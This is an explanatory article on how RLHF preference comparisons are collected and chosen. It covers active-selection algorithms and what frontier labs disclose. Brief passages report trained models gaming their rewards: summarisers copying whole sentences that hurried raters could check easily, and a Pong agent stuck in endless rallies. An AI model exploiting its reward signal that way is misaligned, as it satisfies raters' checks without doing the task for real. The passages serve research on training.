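# How Preference Data Is Selected: Academic Methods and Frontier Lab Practice

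## How preference data is collected and where selection comes in

Preference data are records of a prompt, two answers to it, and which answer somebody judged better. Language model developers use them late in training, after a model has learned to continue text from a large corpus and to follow instructions from worked examples. They use comparisons because nobody can write a formula for a clear explanation or a tactful reply, and writing ideal answers by hand is slow, but most people can read two answers and say which they prefer. Researchers call this training method reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

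A developer can generate far more pairs of answers than it can pay people to judge, so it has to choose which pairs to send to raters (also called labelers or annotators). Academic researchers have proposed algorithms that make this choice based on what the model has learned so far, which is called active selection. Companies have published much less about how they choose. In the *Preference Data* chapter of his textbook, the RLHF researcher Nathan Lambert counts collection among the most opaque parts of the process. As of 2026, he knew of no open model released with both its full human preference data and the methods used to collect it.

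### One comparison from start to finish

An early OpenAI project, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), shows the whole process on a small scale. It trained a model to summarise Reddit posts. In one post, a veterinary assistant writes that only a drug called Comfortis will control their dogs' fleas, but worries about its side effects. The model in training, which researchers call the policy, writes two summaries. One wrongly lists Comfortis among the products that fleas now resist. The other reports that nothing has worked and that Comfortis is no long-term solution, which is not quite right either. A rater writes down what each summary seems to mean before seeing the post, then reads the post and marks on a nine-point scale how confident they are that one summary is better than the other.

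A separate model, the reward model, learns from many thousands of such choices to give any summary a score. Stiennon and colleagues built theirs by adding one layer, which outputs a single number, to a model already trained on summaries. During reinforcement learning, the policy then writes summaries, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring summaries more likely. A penalty keeps the policy close to its starting point, partly because the reward model's scores become unreliable on text unlike its training data. When the penalty was set very low, the scores ended up anti-correlated with raters' preferences. The updated policy can then supply the pairs for the next round.

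The usual link between a rater's choice and a score is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each answer a hidden score r and makes the chance of preferring answer A to answer B depend only on the gap between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Training adjusts the reward model's parameters to make the raters' choices as probable as possible, which means minimising −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)) averaged over all comparisons. Adding ten points to every score would leave these probabilities unchanged, so a score is meaningful only relative to another score for the same prompt.

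Direct preference optimization (DPO) removes the need for a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the same goal of high reward with a penalty of strength β for straying from a reference policy π₀. The best policy π for that goal multiplies π₀'s probability of each answer by exp(r/β) and rescales the results to sum to one. Rearranging this equation gives the reward as β log(π(answer)/π₀(answer)) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term takes a lot of computation, but it cancels because Bradley–Terry uses only the difference in reward between two answers to the same prompt. The resulting loss trains the policy directly on comparisons. It raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, most strongly on pairs that the policy currently ranks the wrong way round. Developers can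 skip the reinforcement-learning stage and its repeated sampling from the policy, but they still need prompts, pairs and judgements, and they still rely on Bradley–Terry. A selection algorithm that needs scores for candidate answers can compute them from the policy's probabilities.

### What the collector decides

Each step of the cycle involves a choice. The prompts determine which subjects the training covers. For each prompt, the collector can pair two samples from the current policy, or pair one with an answer from an older or stronger model, and can look for answers that are close in quality or far apart. Lambert reports that practitioners generally assume the best data is on-policy, meaning that the model in training or a close relative wrote the answers, but he adds that the need for this is poorly documented. Raters also have to be chosen, and OpenAI used screening tests to choose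 them for InstructGPT, its 2022 instruction-following model. A language model, called a judge model, can make the comparisons instead of human raters. Some pairs need neither a rater nor a judge model. In his lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, Lambert gives the example of a correct solution to a mathematics problem paired with an incorrect one.

The retraining schedule constrains the other decisions about selection, because an algorithm can use what it has learned from earlier labels only if the model is updated between choices. One well-known selection rule originally assumed an update after every label, which *BatchBALD* (2019) describes as a bottleneck in deep learning, where retraining takes a long time. Commercial suppliers of human judgements add another constraint through their delivery schedules. In the typical contract that Lambert describes, data arrives in weekly batches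 over about six weeks, so a selection algorithm has only a handful of chances to use earlier labels.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey written for statisticians, treats preference data collection as an experimental design problem in which the goal is to choose the comparisons and raters that reveal the most about the reward within a fixed budget.

### Why some comparisons are worth more than others

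Experimental design pays off only if comparisons differ in what they teach. The simplest argument that they do comes from information theory. Suppose a model forecasts that a rater will prefer answer A with probability p. The entropy of that forecast, in bits, is

h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

and it measures how much, on average, the outcome tells someone who held the forecast. An answer expected to split 50/50 carries 1 bit. One expected to split 95/5 carries about 0.29 bits, because the result is nearly always the expected one. At the same price per label, the even pair yields about three and a half times as much.

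Liu and colleagues get a similar result from the Bradley–Terry model. When the score is a weighted sum of an answer's features, a comparison improves the estimate of the weights in proportion to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for an even pair and 0.0475 for one that splits raters 95/5. The improvement also grows with the difference between the two answers' features. This matters in practice because two nearly identical answers will also split raters evenly, and labeling such a pair adds almost no information about the weights.

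A 50/50 forecast may mean that the reward model has had too little data on answers of this kind, in which case more labels will resolve the uncertainty. It may also mean that people really are evenly split and the model has already learned this, in which case another label will only confirm the split. Uncertainty that more data would remove is called epistemic uncertainty, and the rest is noise in the judgements. A rule that only looks for even forecasts cannot tell them apart. *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues, 2011) cites demonstrations of such a rule repeatedly selecting the noisiest points.

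Houlsby and colleagues proposed a rule that subtracts the noise, called Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement (BALD). It keeps many versions of the model that are all plausible given the data and collects a forecast from each. It then computes the entropy of the average forecast minus the average entropy of the separate forecasts, which gives the expected information gain. They showed that the rule extends from ordinary classification to preferences between two items. The following example uses only two versions of the model.

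| Forecast of version 1 | Forecast of version 2 | Average forecast | Entropy of the average (bits) | Average entropy (bits) | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 95% | 5% | 50% | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| 95% | 95% | 95% | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0 |

The top two rows have the same average forecast, but a label provides 0.71 bits of information where the two versions contradict each other and none where both forecast 50%. Deep learning researchers commonly replace the full set of plausible models with an ensemble of several reward predictors that differ in their training samples or starting points. The predictors' disagreement is a rough measure of epistemic uncertainty.

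Preference labels for language tasks are noisy. In the Reddit project, two researchers agreed on only 73% of comparisons between summaries from one supervised model. Agreement fell to about 65% on the hardest pairs, where both summaries were varied samples from a single policy trained by reinforcement learning. On-policy collection produces many pairs of roughly that kind. The amount of noise depends partly on how carefully people label. A majority vote of three raters matched the researchers' choice 77% of the time, against 72% for a single rater, and researchers who had discussed a comparison agreed about 95% of the time. Lambert also lists as an open question whether disagreement between raters is noise or a sign that they want different things. A reward model that gives each answer one score can't represent such differences.

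### Selection in 2017, and in the first language experiments

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), from OpenAI and DeepMind, scaled learning from comparisons up to deep reinforcement learning and used disagreement between reward predictors to select the comparisons. Raters compared pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, to train simulated robots and Atari players. The system used three reward predictors, each fitted to a random resample of the comparisons collected so far. To choose the next queries, it drew ten times as many candidate pairs as the raters would see, had each predictor estimate the probability that one clip would be preferred over the other, and kept the pairs whose estimates varied most. Three estimates of 50% have zero variance, so the rule does not prioritize pairs that the predictors agree are even.

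The team then compared the rule with random queries on the robotics tasks, with 700 labels and five runs each, and on the Atari games, with 5,500 labels and three runs each. The results were mixed. Christiano and colleagues call their rule "a crude approximation" and report that it made performance worse in some tasks. The labels came from a program that always preferred the clip with the higher true reward, so the experiment did not test how the rule handles the errors of real raters. They do not explain the failures, but they say they would rather have chosen queries by the expected value of the information in each answer. This differs from disagreement because predictors can disagree about behaviour that will never matter to the finished policy.

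The same experiments gave much stronger evidence for collecting labels throughout training than for choosing what to label. When all the labels came from the beginning of training, the Pong player sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to endless rallies.

Two years later, OpenAI applied the method to language models, with three of the 2017 authors on the team. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) describes no uncertainty-based selection. The team drew prompts from a dataset, sampled four answers to each from the policy, and had a rater pick the best, which spread the effort of reading each prompt over more answers. They kept collecting labels during training and retrained the reward model 19 times after its first fit. This seemed to help with summaries, where raters preferred the resulting model to one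 trained only on early labels in about two-thirds of comparisons, though the team warned that such gaps could be largely random variation between runs. It made no difference for simpler tasks, such as continuing a story in a cheerful tone.

Live collection was also difficult to manage, because a bug in any component broke the whole training run, and some of a careless rater's labels might already have gone into the reward model by the time anyone noticed. Ziegler and colleagues decided to collect labels in batches from then on. They noted that batches suit active learning well, and cited methods based on entropy and on gradients. Their main worry was that the summarisers had learned to copy. The models lifted whole sentences 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news articles, perhaps because a rater in a hurry can check a copied sentence quickly. The team concluded that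 label quality had limited the results.

The 2020 Reddit project adopted batched collection but not active learning. Stiennon and colleagues focused on the raters, providing paid training, a shared chat room and office hours, and dismissing the weakest performers. They write that they had no "systematic plan" for which policies to sample from and chose what seemed best at the time. By their published counts, more than half of the roughly 65,000 comparisons behind the final reward model involved only human-written summaries and samples from two early supervised models. About 8,700 more compared two samples from the same reinforcement-learned policy.

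Neither language project compared a selection rule with random choice, so neither shows that such a rule would have failed. Stiennon and colleagues did try discarding low-confidence labels after collection, but found that keeping them worked better, even though they were less useful than confident ones. In their experiments, doubling the number of comparisons raised the reward model's accuracy by about 1.1%, while doubling the size of the model raised it by about 1.8%. By that estimate, a selection rule that made each label as useful as two would have raised accuracy by about 1.1%, or reached the same accuracy with half the labels.

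## What labs publish about their preference data

When OpenAI described its Reddit summariser in 2020, it published the number of comparisons for each combination of policies. Frontier labs, the companies that build the strongest models, now publish far longer documents with each release, but these contain nothing that specific about training data. The main document is the system card, or model card, which consists mostly of safety tests and capability scores. EU law also requires companies to publish a summary of a model's training data, and some companies describe their training in privacy notices. These documents show that frontier labs still collect human judgements of answers, but include almost nothing about how the labs choose what people judge.

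### What the frontier labs disclose

Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with different safeguards, devotes about one of its more than 200 pages to training data and crowd workers. It lists public internet text, public and private datasets, and synthetic data from other models. It also says that workers on data platforms help through "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". "Preference selection" here almost certainly means that workers pick the better answer, not that an algorithm picks what they see. Anthropic released version 5.2 in November, and Mowshowitz's review of the newer card, *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), found no meaningful differences in the training summary.

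Anthropic gives a little more detail in two other places. In a notice about personal data on its website, it explains that the model generates several responses to a prompt and human reviewers evaluate them for quality, helpfulness, safety and accuracy. This implies that at least some of the responses are on-policy. Anthropic does not specify whether reviewers compare the responses or score each one separately, or which models the description applies to. Its *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), filed for Claude Opus 5 under the EU rules, lists "prompts and preference data used during reinforcement learning" among both the text and the images in the training corpus. It also counts users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback as training data, along with data from Anthropic employees' use of unreleased models. A thumbs-up rates a single response, so it does not provide a comparison by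 itself.

OpenAI discloses less about human judgements. The section on data and training in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has three paragraphs. The first two mention diverse datasets, filtering to reduce personal information, and reinforcement learning that teaches the model to reason before it answers. The third covers benchmark scores for older models. The section does not mention prompts, raters or comparisons. Elsewhere, OpenAI credits the model's better behaviour partly to its "grading during reinforcement learning", without explaining there who or what does the grading.

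OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is more informative about where data comes from. OpenAI may train on conversations from ChatGPT and its coding product Codex, depending on users' settings, so some prompts may come from real users. The company and its vendors also create data, sometimes with experienced professionals who produce examples of office work. OpenAI also generates synthetic data for domains, languages, tasks and formats in which specialised training data is scarce. This is the closest either company comes to stating a principle of selection, but it applies to broad categories of material and doesn't explain how to choose between prompts in the same category. OpenAI applies the summary to all later releases in the model's life cycle, presumably including GPT-6.2.

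Google's November 2025 card for Gemini 3 Pro gives a longer list of sources, including user data from Google's products, synthetic data, and datasets that Google acquires or generates in the course of its business or directly from its workforce. That last item could cover comparisons by employees or contractors, but the wording is too broad to tell. xAI's August 2025 card for Grok 4 names human feedback as one of several reinforcement-learning techniques and lists users and contractors among its data sources. Both companies have since released newer models, so these cards may not reflect what they disclose now.

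| Lab and document | Source of prompts | Raters | How comparisons form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, introduction | General training sources only | Workers on data platforms | Workers do "preference selection"; no method |
| Anthropic, notice on model training | Possibly users' chats, among general sources | "Human reviewers" | Several model answers per prompt; no rule for choosing them |
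| Anthropic, EU summary for Claude Opus 5 | Names reinforcement-learning prompts, but not their origin | No description | Names preference data; no method |
| OpenAI, card for GPT-6 Astra, data and training section | No description | No description | No description |
| OpenAI, EU summary for GPT-6 Astra | Possibly users' chats; vendors and professionals create some data | Vendors and professionals, but not explicitly as raters | No description |
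| Google, card for Gemini 3 Pro (2025) | User data and other general sources | Possibly its own workforce | No description |
| xAI, card for Grok 4 (2025) | Users and contractors, among general sources | Human feedback, from unspecified people | No description |

The last column is the emptiest because no company explains in these documents whether it pairs two samples from one policy or answers from different models, whether it looks for answers of similar quality, or whether an algorithm helps choose the pairs. Anthropic's notice comes closest, but its description is general enough to fit the 2019 experiments of Ziegler and colleagues as well as a modern system.

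### Where most of the detail comes from

Outsiders know much more about companies that publish full training reports. Meta's papers on Llama 2 (2023) and Llama 3 (2024) are the best-known examples, and the Llama 2 paper gives statistics for each batch of comparisons. Nvidia published a report on its Nemotron-4 340B model and released preference data alongside the model. Apple's 2024 report on its foundation models covers reward-model training and data filtering. The nonprofit Ai2 published the preference datasets and code for its Tülu 3 models, so others can inspect the final data. DeepSeek's reports are most detailed on rewards and training algorithms.

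In a 2024 post on his newsletter Interconnects, Lambert compared several of these reports. He says most of the Llama 3.1 report covers data curation, with separate procedures for each subject. Apple's report is less detailed. It describes how Apple tuned its mixture of instruction examples by experiment, but its general discussion of data quality is what Lambert calls a "bland statement" that quality is the key to success. He counts five rounds of preference training for Llama 2, six for Llama 3.1 and four for Nemotron. With six rounds, a selection algorithm could use earlier labels five times, but the count does not show that Meta used such an algorithm.

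It is harder to establish whether these reports also describe what frontier labs do. Lambert argued in 2024 that they do, at least in outline. He noted that Meta, Nvidia and Apple had arrived at similar recipes, with repeated rounds of training, heavy filtering and a good deal of synthetic data, and that this matched what he had heard about OpenAI's post-training team. The agreement between the three companies is evidence that the general approach works, but the argument about OpenAI rests on hearsay.

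The three companies also differed more in how they obtained preference labels than in the overall shape of their training. Lambert describes Meta as buying large amounts of human comparison data, whereas Nvidia replaced much of this human data with synthetic data. If companies that publish their methods differ on this, one company's methods are a poor guide to those of a company that doesn't publish.

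A frontier lab with a popular chatbot can also draw prompts from its users and find out which requests go badly, while a developer without one has to write or buy prompts. A company with a stronger internal model can use it to generate or judge answers. The published reports are also ageing. Lambert expected the next generation of models from OpenAI and Google to "reset post-training practices", and OpenAI now describes reinforcement learning mainly as a way of teaching models to reason. Much of that training can rely on checkable answers instead of human preferences. The Llama and Apple reports therefore show that a large company found a practice workable in 2023 or 2024, but not that OpenAI or Anthropic follows it in 2026.

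### What disclosure rules and audits cover

California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a high-level summary of their training datasets. The law counts fine-tuning as training, so it appears to cover preference data. Developers must describe the sources or owners of the datasets, the approximate number of data points, the dates of collection, any cleaning or processing and its purpose, and any use of synthetic data. For labelled data, they must also name the types of label.

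A thorough statement under this law might disclose that a company bought between one and ten million pairwise preference labels from contractors during 2025, which would be more than any frontier lab's card in the table discloses. But the law has no item on how a developer decided what to label, and its item on data cleaning doesn't cover which comparisons to buy, so a company could comply fully without disclosing its selection rule. xAI sued to block the law in December 2025, arguing that compliance would force it to give up trade secrets, so at least one frontier lab regards even this level of detail as commercially sensitive.

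The EU summary has a similar limit because it is meant to increase transparency and help parties such as copyright holders exercise their rights, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The duty to publish began on 2 August 2025, and enforcement began a year later. The law firm Mishcon de Reya puts the maximum fine for failing to provide a summary at 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

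Providers fill in a standard form, the European Commission's *Template for the Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2025). Comparisons by a judge model belong in Section 2.5, which covers synthetic data, including AI feedback for reinforcement learning. Comparisons by people belong in Section 2.6, which covers datasets that people labelled for the provider and human data from reinforcement learning. Providers describe this human data in their own words.

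The only field on choosing part of a larger collection concerns public datasets. A provider that used part of a large public dataset must indicate its general approach to selecting that part. A public dataset counts as large when it exceeds 3% of all the public data of its kind used in training. For a company that trained on one trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) from public text datasets, the threshold would be 30 billion tokens. A million comparisons at 2,000 tokens each come to 2 billion, so even a very big public preference dataset would fall below the threshold. In the section on removing illegal content, the Commission also states that the measures to report exclude "data selection practices", such as choosing data to make a model more capable.

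Companies may disclose more than the form requires. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) calls the form a "common minimal baseline" and includes optional fields throughout. OpenAI and Anthropic both answered that the last optional field, for other information about data processing, was not applicable.

Even the compulsory fields give labs considerable discretion over what to disclose. In section 2.6 of the Claude Opus 5 summary, where labs can describe human-labelled data, Anthropic mentions only physical texts that it acquired, although it names preference data earlier in the document. Anthropic may have classed its human comparisons as private third-party datasets, since outside platforms supply the workers, or judge models may have made most of the comparisons. A reader who looked only at section 2.6 might wrongly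 conclude that Anthropic used no preference data.

*GPAI Training Transparency*, a project of the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin, has found 80 of these summaries and lists 46 models that appear to need one but lack it. It gives each summary two grades from A+ to F, one for transparency and one for usefulness. GPT-6 Astra received a C+ and a D+, Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 a C and a D+, Gemini 3 Pro a C+ and a C, and Grok 4.5 a C for both. The best grades went to small developers such as the French company Pleias.

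DeepSeek-V4 received a D+ for both, even though DeepSeek is known for its technical reports. The grades measure how well a company completed a form designed largely for rights holders, so a company that explains its training methods at length elsewhere can still get a low grade. A company could also get an A+ without revealing how it selects comparisons, because the form has no field for that.

Researchers at Stanford and other universities compile the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers on 100 indicators, including some about the people who produce preference data. The indicators on data cover how a company acquires it, the main sources of new human-made data, the instructions that workers receive, and their pay, location and legal protections. In the December 2025 edition, the average score was 40, down from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95 and xAI 14.

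In Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*, Google scored 0 on an indicator about the five largest sources of usage data from its own products. Naming those sources would show which kinds of users a company's prompts might come from. Full disclosure of instructions would also be valuable because it would show what raters look for when they judge an answer. None of these indicators covers the earlier step of choosing which answers raters see.

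### How to interpret silence

A selection method may be missing from a document because the company does not use it, because the company wants to keep it secret, or because the staff who wrote the document thought it too minor to include. How much the silence reveals depends on how likely the company would have been to mention the method if it did use it. Call that chance d, and let u be the probability, before reading the document, that the company uses the method. If companies never describe methods they don't use, Bayes' rule gives the probability after finding no mention:

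P(used | no mention) = u(1 − d) / (u(1 − d) + 1 − u)

If a reader starts with u = 30%, silence in a document where the company would almost never discuss the method (d = 2%) leaves the probability at about 30%. With d = 50%, silence lowers it to 18%, and with d = 80%, to 8%. These inputs are only illustrations, but they show why silence in a detailed training report is stronger evidence against use of the method than silence in a system card.

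For system cards, EU summaries and AB 2013 statements, d is close to zero. These documents cover safety tests or the origins of data, and selection rules fall under neither subject. OpenAI's card does not mention active selection, but this is hardly any evidence that OpenAI does not use it. It is not evidence of secret use either, since a company that picked its comparisons at random would probably have written the same card.

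Changes in wording between editions need the same caution. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* quotes the card for Claude 4, in which Anthropic listed "data provided by data-labeling services and paid contractors" among its sources. The equivalent paragraph in the card for version 5.1 omits that phrase. The omission does not show that Anthropic had stopped paying people for data, because the next section describes platform workers who help with preferences.

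The more detail a training report gives about how preference data was collected, the more we can infer from what it leaves out. If a company explains how it generated answers, how many rounds it ran and which labels it discarded, then a sophisticated rule for choosing pairs would be a strange omission. Secrecy is a less convincing explanation once the company has published its data and code. The company may still have thought the method too minor to report, especially if it was a simple rule. An engineer who drops near-identical pairs before sending them to raters is selecting data, but might call it cleaning or not write it down at all. An omission is therefore stronger evidence against an elaborate algorithm that needs an ensemble and regular retraining than against a simple filter.

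An explicit statement is better evidence than silence. Stiennon and colleagues wrote in 2020 that they had no systematic plan for which policies to sample from, which settles the question for that project. Positive statements in cards and legal filings are also fairly dependable, because a false one could expose the company to legal action or public embarrassment. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 summary mentions preference data, which is good evidence that the company used some, but not of how much it used or whether the data still mattered to the result.

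A lab's research paper usually describes an experiment well enough for others to check, but it doesn't establish that the lab used the method in a product. For instance, the disagreement rule from 2017 does not appear in OpenAI's account of how it collected comparisons for language models in 2019. A paper shows that people at the company knew about a method and what happened when they tried it. Evidence that a released model used the method has to come from a report on that model.

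Vendors, the firms that recruit and manage raters for the labs, can reveal details that the labs leave out, but it can be hard to tell whether those details describe the lab's practice or the vendor's. Tom's Guide's *Claude AI training leak reveals trusted and banned websites* reports that a leaked document from the vendor Surge AI listed which websites workers could use when writing prompts and answers for Claude. The list allowed Bloomberg and the Mayo Clinic but banned more than 50 others, including Reddit and *The New York Times*. Anthropic said it had no prior knowledge of the list, according to the newsletter Pascal's Chatbot Q&As. If that is right, Surge AI chose the rule, not Anthropic. Vendors' marketing is even weaker evidence, because vendors have an interest in making their methods sound advanced and their clients sound committed to them.

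Workers have less reason than a lab to exaggerate its sophistication, and they know firsthand how many answers the screen shows, the rating scale, the instructions, the pay and the time allowed for each task. Matching accounts from several workers may be more trustworthy on these details than a company's general description. But workers see only the pairs they are given, and they can't tell from the screen how those pairs were selected. The same pair could have come from a random draw, a manager's request for more medical questions or an algorithm that ranked a thousand candidates.

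## Algorithms that choose which answers to compare

Most published selection algorithms take a prompt, a set of candidate answers, and a reward model or policy trained on the comparisons collected so far. They return two answers for a rater to compare or, in some cases, a decision not to ask. Theorists treat this as a dueling bandit problem, in which a learner repeatedly picks two options and finds out only which one won. They judge an algorithm by its regret (the total reward it loses by not always choosing the best answer) or by the number of labels it needs to reach a given accuracy.

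Researchers disagree about what makes a label useful. A comparison that helps identify the best answer may barely improve the reward model on other comparisons, and one that decides between two closely matched answers may be a poor training example for the policy.

### Ensembles of reward heads

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues selected the pairs of video clips on which three reward predictors disagreed most. *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024) adapted the idea to language models using an epistemic neural network, whose prediction changes with an extra input called an index. The spread of predictions across index values measures epistemic uncertainty. In this paper, the index selects one of ten small networks, called heads. The heads share a frozen backbone, the language model Gemini Nano, which turns a prompt and an answer into a list of numbers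 that each head converts into a score.

All ten heads train on the same comparisons with the usual Bradley–Terry loss, plus a penalty for moving away from their random starting weights. The loss outweighs the penalty where there are many relevant comparisons, so the heads give similar scores. Their scores differ where there are few, because each head stays near its own starting weights.

Dwaracherla and colleagues tested two ways of using this disagreement. One, which they call infomax, works as follows:

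1. Gemini Nano writes 100 candidate answers to a prompt, which form 4,950 possible pairs.
2. The algorithm makes M random draws from the ten heads (M was 30 in the experiments).
3. For each pair and each draw, it computes the probability that a rater would choose answer y over answer y′, p = σ(r(y) − r(y′)).
4. It selects the pair with the largest variance across draws, Σ(p − p̄)² / (M − 1), where p̄ is the average of the M probabilities.

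The published pseudocode writes the probability as R/(R + R′), which matches Bradley–Terry only if R is the exponential of the score.

Like BALD, this rule passes over pairs that every head expects to split evenly, as an example with four heads shows.

| Pair | Forecasts of the four heads | Average forecast | Entropy of the average (bits) | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
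| B | 0.1, 0.1, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.16 |

Entropy alone ties the pairs, while the variance rule picks B. (Dividing by M − 1 instead of M gives 0.21, which doesn't change the order.)

This works only if the heads disagree for the right reason, and checking that requires forecasts of several labels at once rather than single labels. If two raters judged pair A, the model would predict that they agree half the time. For pair B it would predict 82% agreement, because the true probability is either 0.1 or 0.9, and in either case both raters would probably pick the same answer. Dwaracherla and colleagues scored joint forecasts of this kind and found that the ensemble did much better than a single reward model, although the two were about equally good at forecasting single labels.

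Even well-founded disagreement can concern answers that nobody would want. Suppose pair B consists of two weak answers, B1 and B2, and the same prompt has two stronger candidates, C1 and C2. The four heads give these scores:

| Answer | Head 1 | Head 2 | Head 3 | Head 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | 0 | 0 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| B2 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 0 | 0 |
| C1 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| C2 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

Infomax still chooses B1 and B2, because the variance for C1 and C2 is only 0.05. But every head already ranks both B answers below both C answers, so comparing B1 and B2 would not help find the best answer.

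The team's other rule, double Thompson sampling, avoids this. It draws one head at random and takes that head's highest-scoring answer, then draws another head and does the same. If both draws produce the same answer, it redraws the second up to 30 times before using a random candidate instead. In the example, it almost always compares C1 with C2. An answer's chance of selection depends on how many heads rank it first, so the rule mostly picks answers that might be the best. In the team's experiments, infomax did well early but later fell far behind double Thompson sampling.

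Double Thompson sampling has regret guarantees for dueling bandits, but the evidence for using it with a language model is experimental. In those experiments, a larger reward model, built on Gemini Pro and fitted to human comparisons, simulated the raters. The team also left the policy unchanged and used the finished reward model only to pick the best of 100 answers from Gemini Nano.

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), a later Google DeepMind project, removes that last simplification. It updates both the reward model and the policy after every 64 comparisons, and uses an ensemble of heads to guide the choice of answers. It also trains the reward model's backbone, which was frozen in the 2024 work. The raters are still simulated, and the team says it does not aim to give enough detail for others to reproduce the results.

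### Experimental design and near-ties

Experimental design, a branch of statistics, calculates how much a comparison would teach instead of estimating it from disagreement. The calculation assumes that an answer's score is a weighted sum of known features, r = θ·φ, where φ might be the list of numbers from a language model's last layer. Let Δφ be the difference between the two answers' features. In the survey by Liu and colleagues, one comparison contributes

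I = p(1 − p) Δφ Δφᵀ

to the Fisher information, a matrix that records how precisely the data determine each combination of weights. Adding up the contributions of all the comparisons gives a total, M. A D-optimal design is the batch of comparisons that maximises log det M, the logarithm of the matrix's determinant. A larger determinant means a smaller region of plausible weights.

An algorithm can build such a batch greedily. Adding one comparison raises log det M by

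log(1 + p(1 − p) Δφᵀ M⁻¹ Δφ)

so it computes this gain for every candidate pair, adds the best one, updates M and repeats. Suppose there are two features and M has 4 and 1 on its diagonal, which means that past comparisons say more about the first feature. An even pair that differs by one unit in the first feature would raise the determinant from 4 to 4.25, while one that differs in the second would raise it to 5. The rule therefore chooses the second pair. It also avoids near-duplicates, because a batch gains little from repeating a contrast that it already contains.

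Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue that a D-optimal design, which shrinks the overall uncertainty about the weights, has the wrong target if the goal is to predict which answer wins. The related G-optimal design shrinks the largest uncertainty about any pair. Neither design accounts for whether the uncertainty leaves the winner in doubt. If the estimated gap between two answers' scores is 3, give or take 1, the winner is already clear. If the estimate is 0.3, give or take 0.8, the winner is still in doubt, even though the range is narrower.

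Their design objective therefore divides the uncertainty about each pair by the size of its true score gap:

minimise over λ: the maximum over pairs of √(Δφᵀ H(λ)⁻¹ Δφ) / |θ·Δφ|

Here λ is the share of labels that each pair receives, and H(λ) is the average information per label under those shares. Near-ties have small denominators, so the design directs labels towards the comparisons that best resolve them. The true weights θ are unknown in advance, so the algorithm works in rounds. In each round, it estimates the weights, drops pairs whose estimated gap exceeds a threshold, halves the threshold and collects more labels.

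Zhao and Jun also give a simpler greedy rule. For each pair, it subtracts the size of the estimated gap from the margin of error, then requests a label for the pair with the highest result. The two pairs above score −2 and 0.5, so the near-tie gets the label.

They prove that the round-based algorithm correctly predicts the winner of every pair with high probability. The number of labels it needs depends mainly on ρ*, the square of the design objective's minimum value. The bound is therefore instance-dependent (lower for an easy set of pairs than for a hard one), whereas earlier guarantees covered only the worst case. They also prove a lower bound on the number of labels that any equally reliable algorithm needs. Ignoring constants and logarithms, ρ* is at most 2.8 times that lower bound if no score gap is larger than 3, and at most 19 times if gaps reach 5.

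A separate theorem for the greedy rule shows how much the location of the uncertainty can matter. Suppose d pairs have no features in common with each other, and all have a score gap of 1 except one, which has a small gap ε. A G-optimal rule needs on the order of d/ε² labels because it spreads them evenly, while the greedy rule needs on the order of d + 1/ε². With 100 pairs and ε = 0.1, that is 10,000 labels for the G-optimal rule and 200 for the greedy rule, again ignoring constants and logarithms.

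The example also shows a weakness in the goal, which can require many labels to determine which of two nearly equal answers is slightly better. A gap of 0.1 means that raters split 52.5 to 47.5, and identifying the winner with 95% confidence from that pair's labels alone takes about 1,500 labels. The proofs exclude exact ties, which no number of labels could resolve. Zhao and Jun defend the goal by arguing that a reward model should rank all answers well, not just find the best, but they leave open how much the final policy benefits from better rankings.

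### Asking only when the model is unsure

Another way to save labels is to let the training process propose pairs and pay a rater to label only some of them. Ji, He and Gu (2024) developed a theoretical version, APPO, and a practical one, ADPO, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries*.

APPO again assumes that scores are weighted sums of known features. In each round, it draws one answer at random and picks a second that maximizes the estimated score lead over the first plus a bonus for uncertainty. If past comparisons already cover the difference between the two answers' features well, it doesn't ask a rater. Otherwise, it replaces the second answer with one sampled from the current policy, asks a rater to compare the pair, and updates its estimates and the policy.

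Ji and colleagues prove that, with d features and a gap of at least Δ between the best answer and any worse one, regret grows no faster than d²/Δ and the number of labels no faster than d²/Δ², up to logarithms. Neither bound increases with the number of rounds, so after a while the algorithm can keep running without requesting more labels. However, setting its threshold requires knowing Δ.

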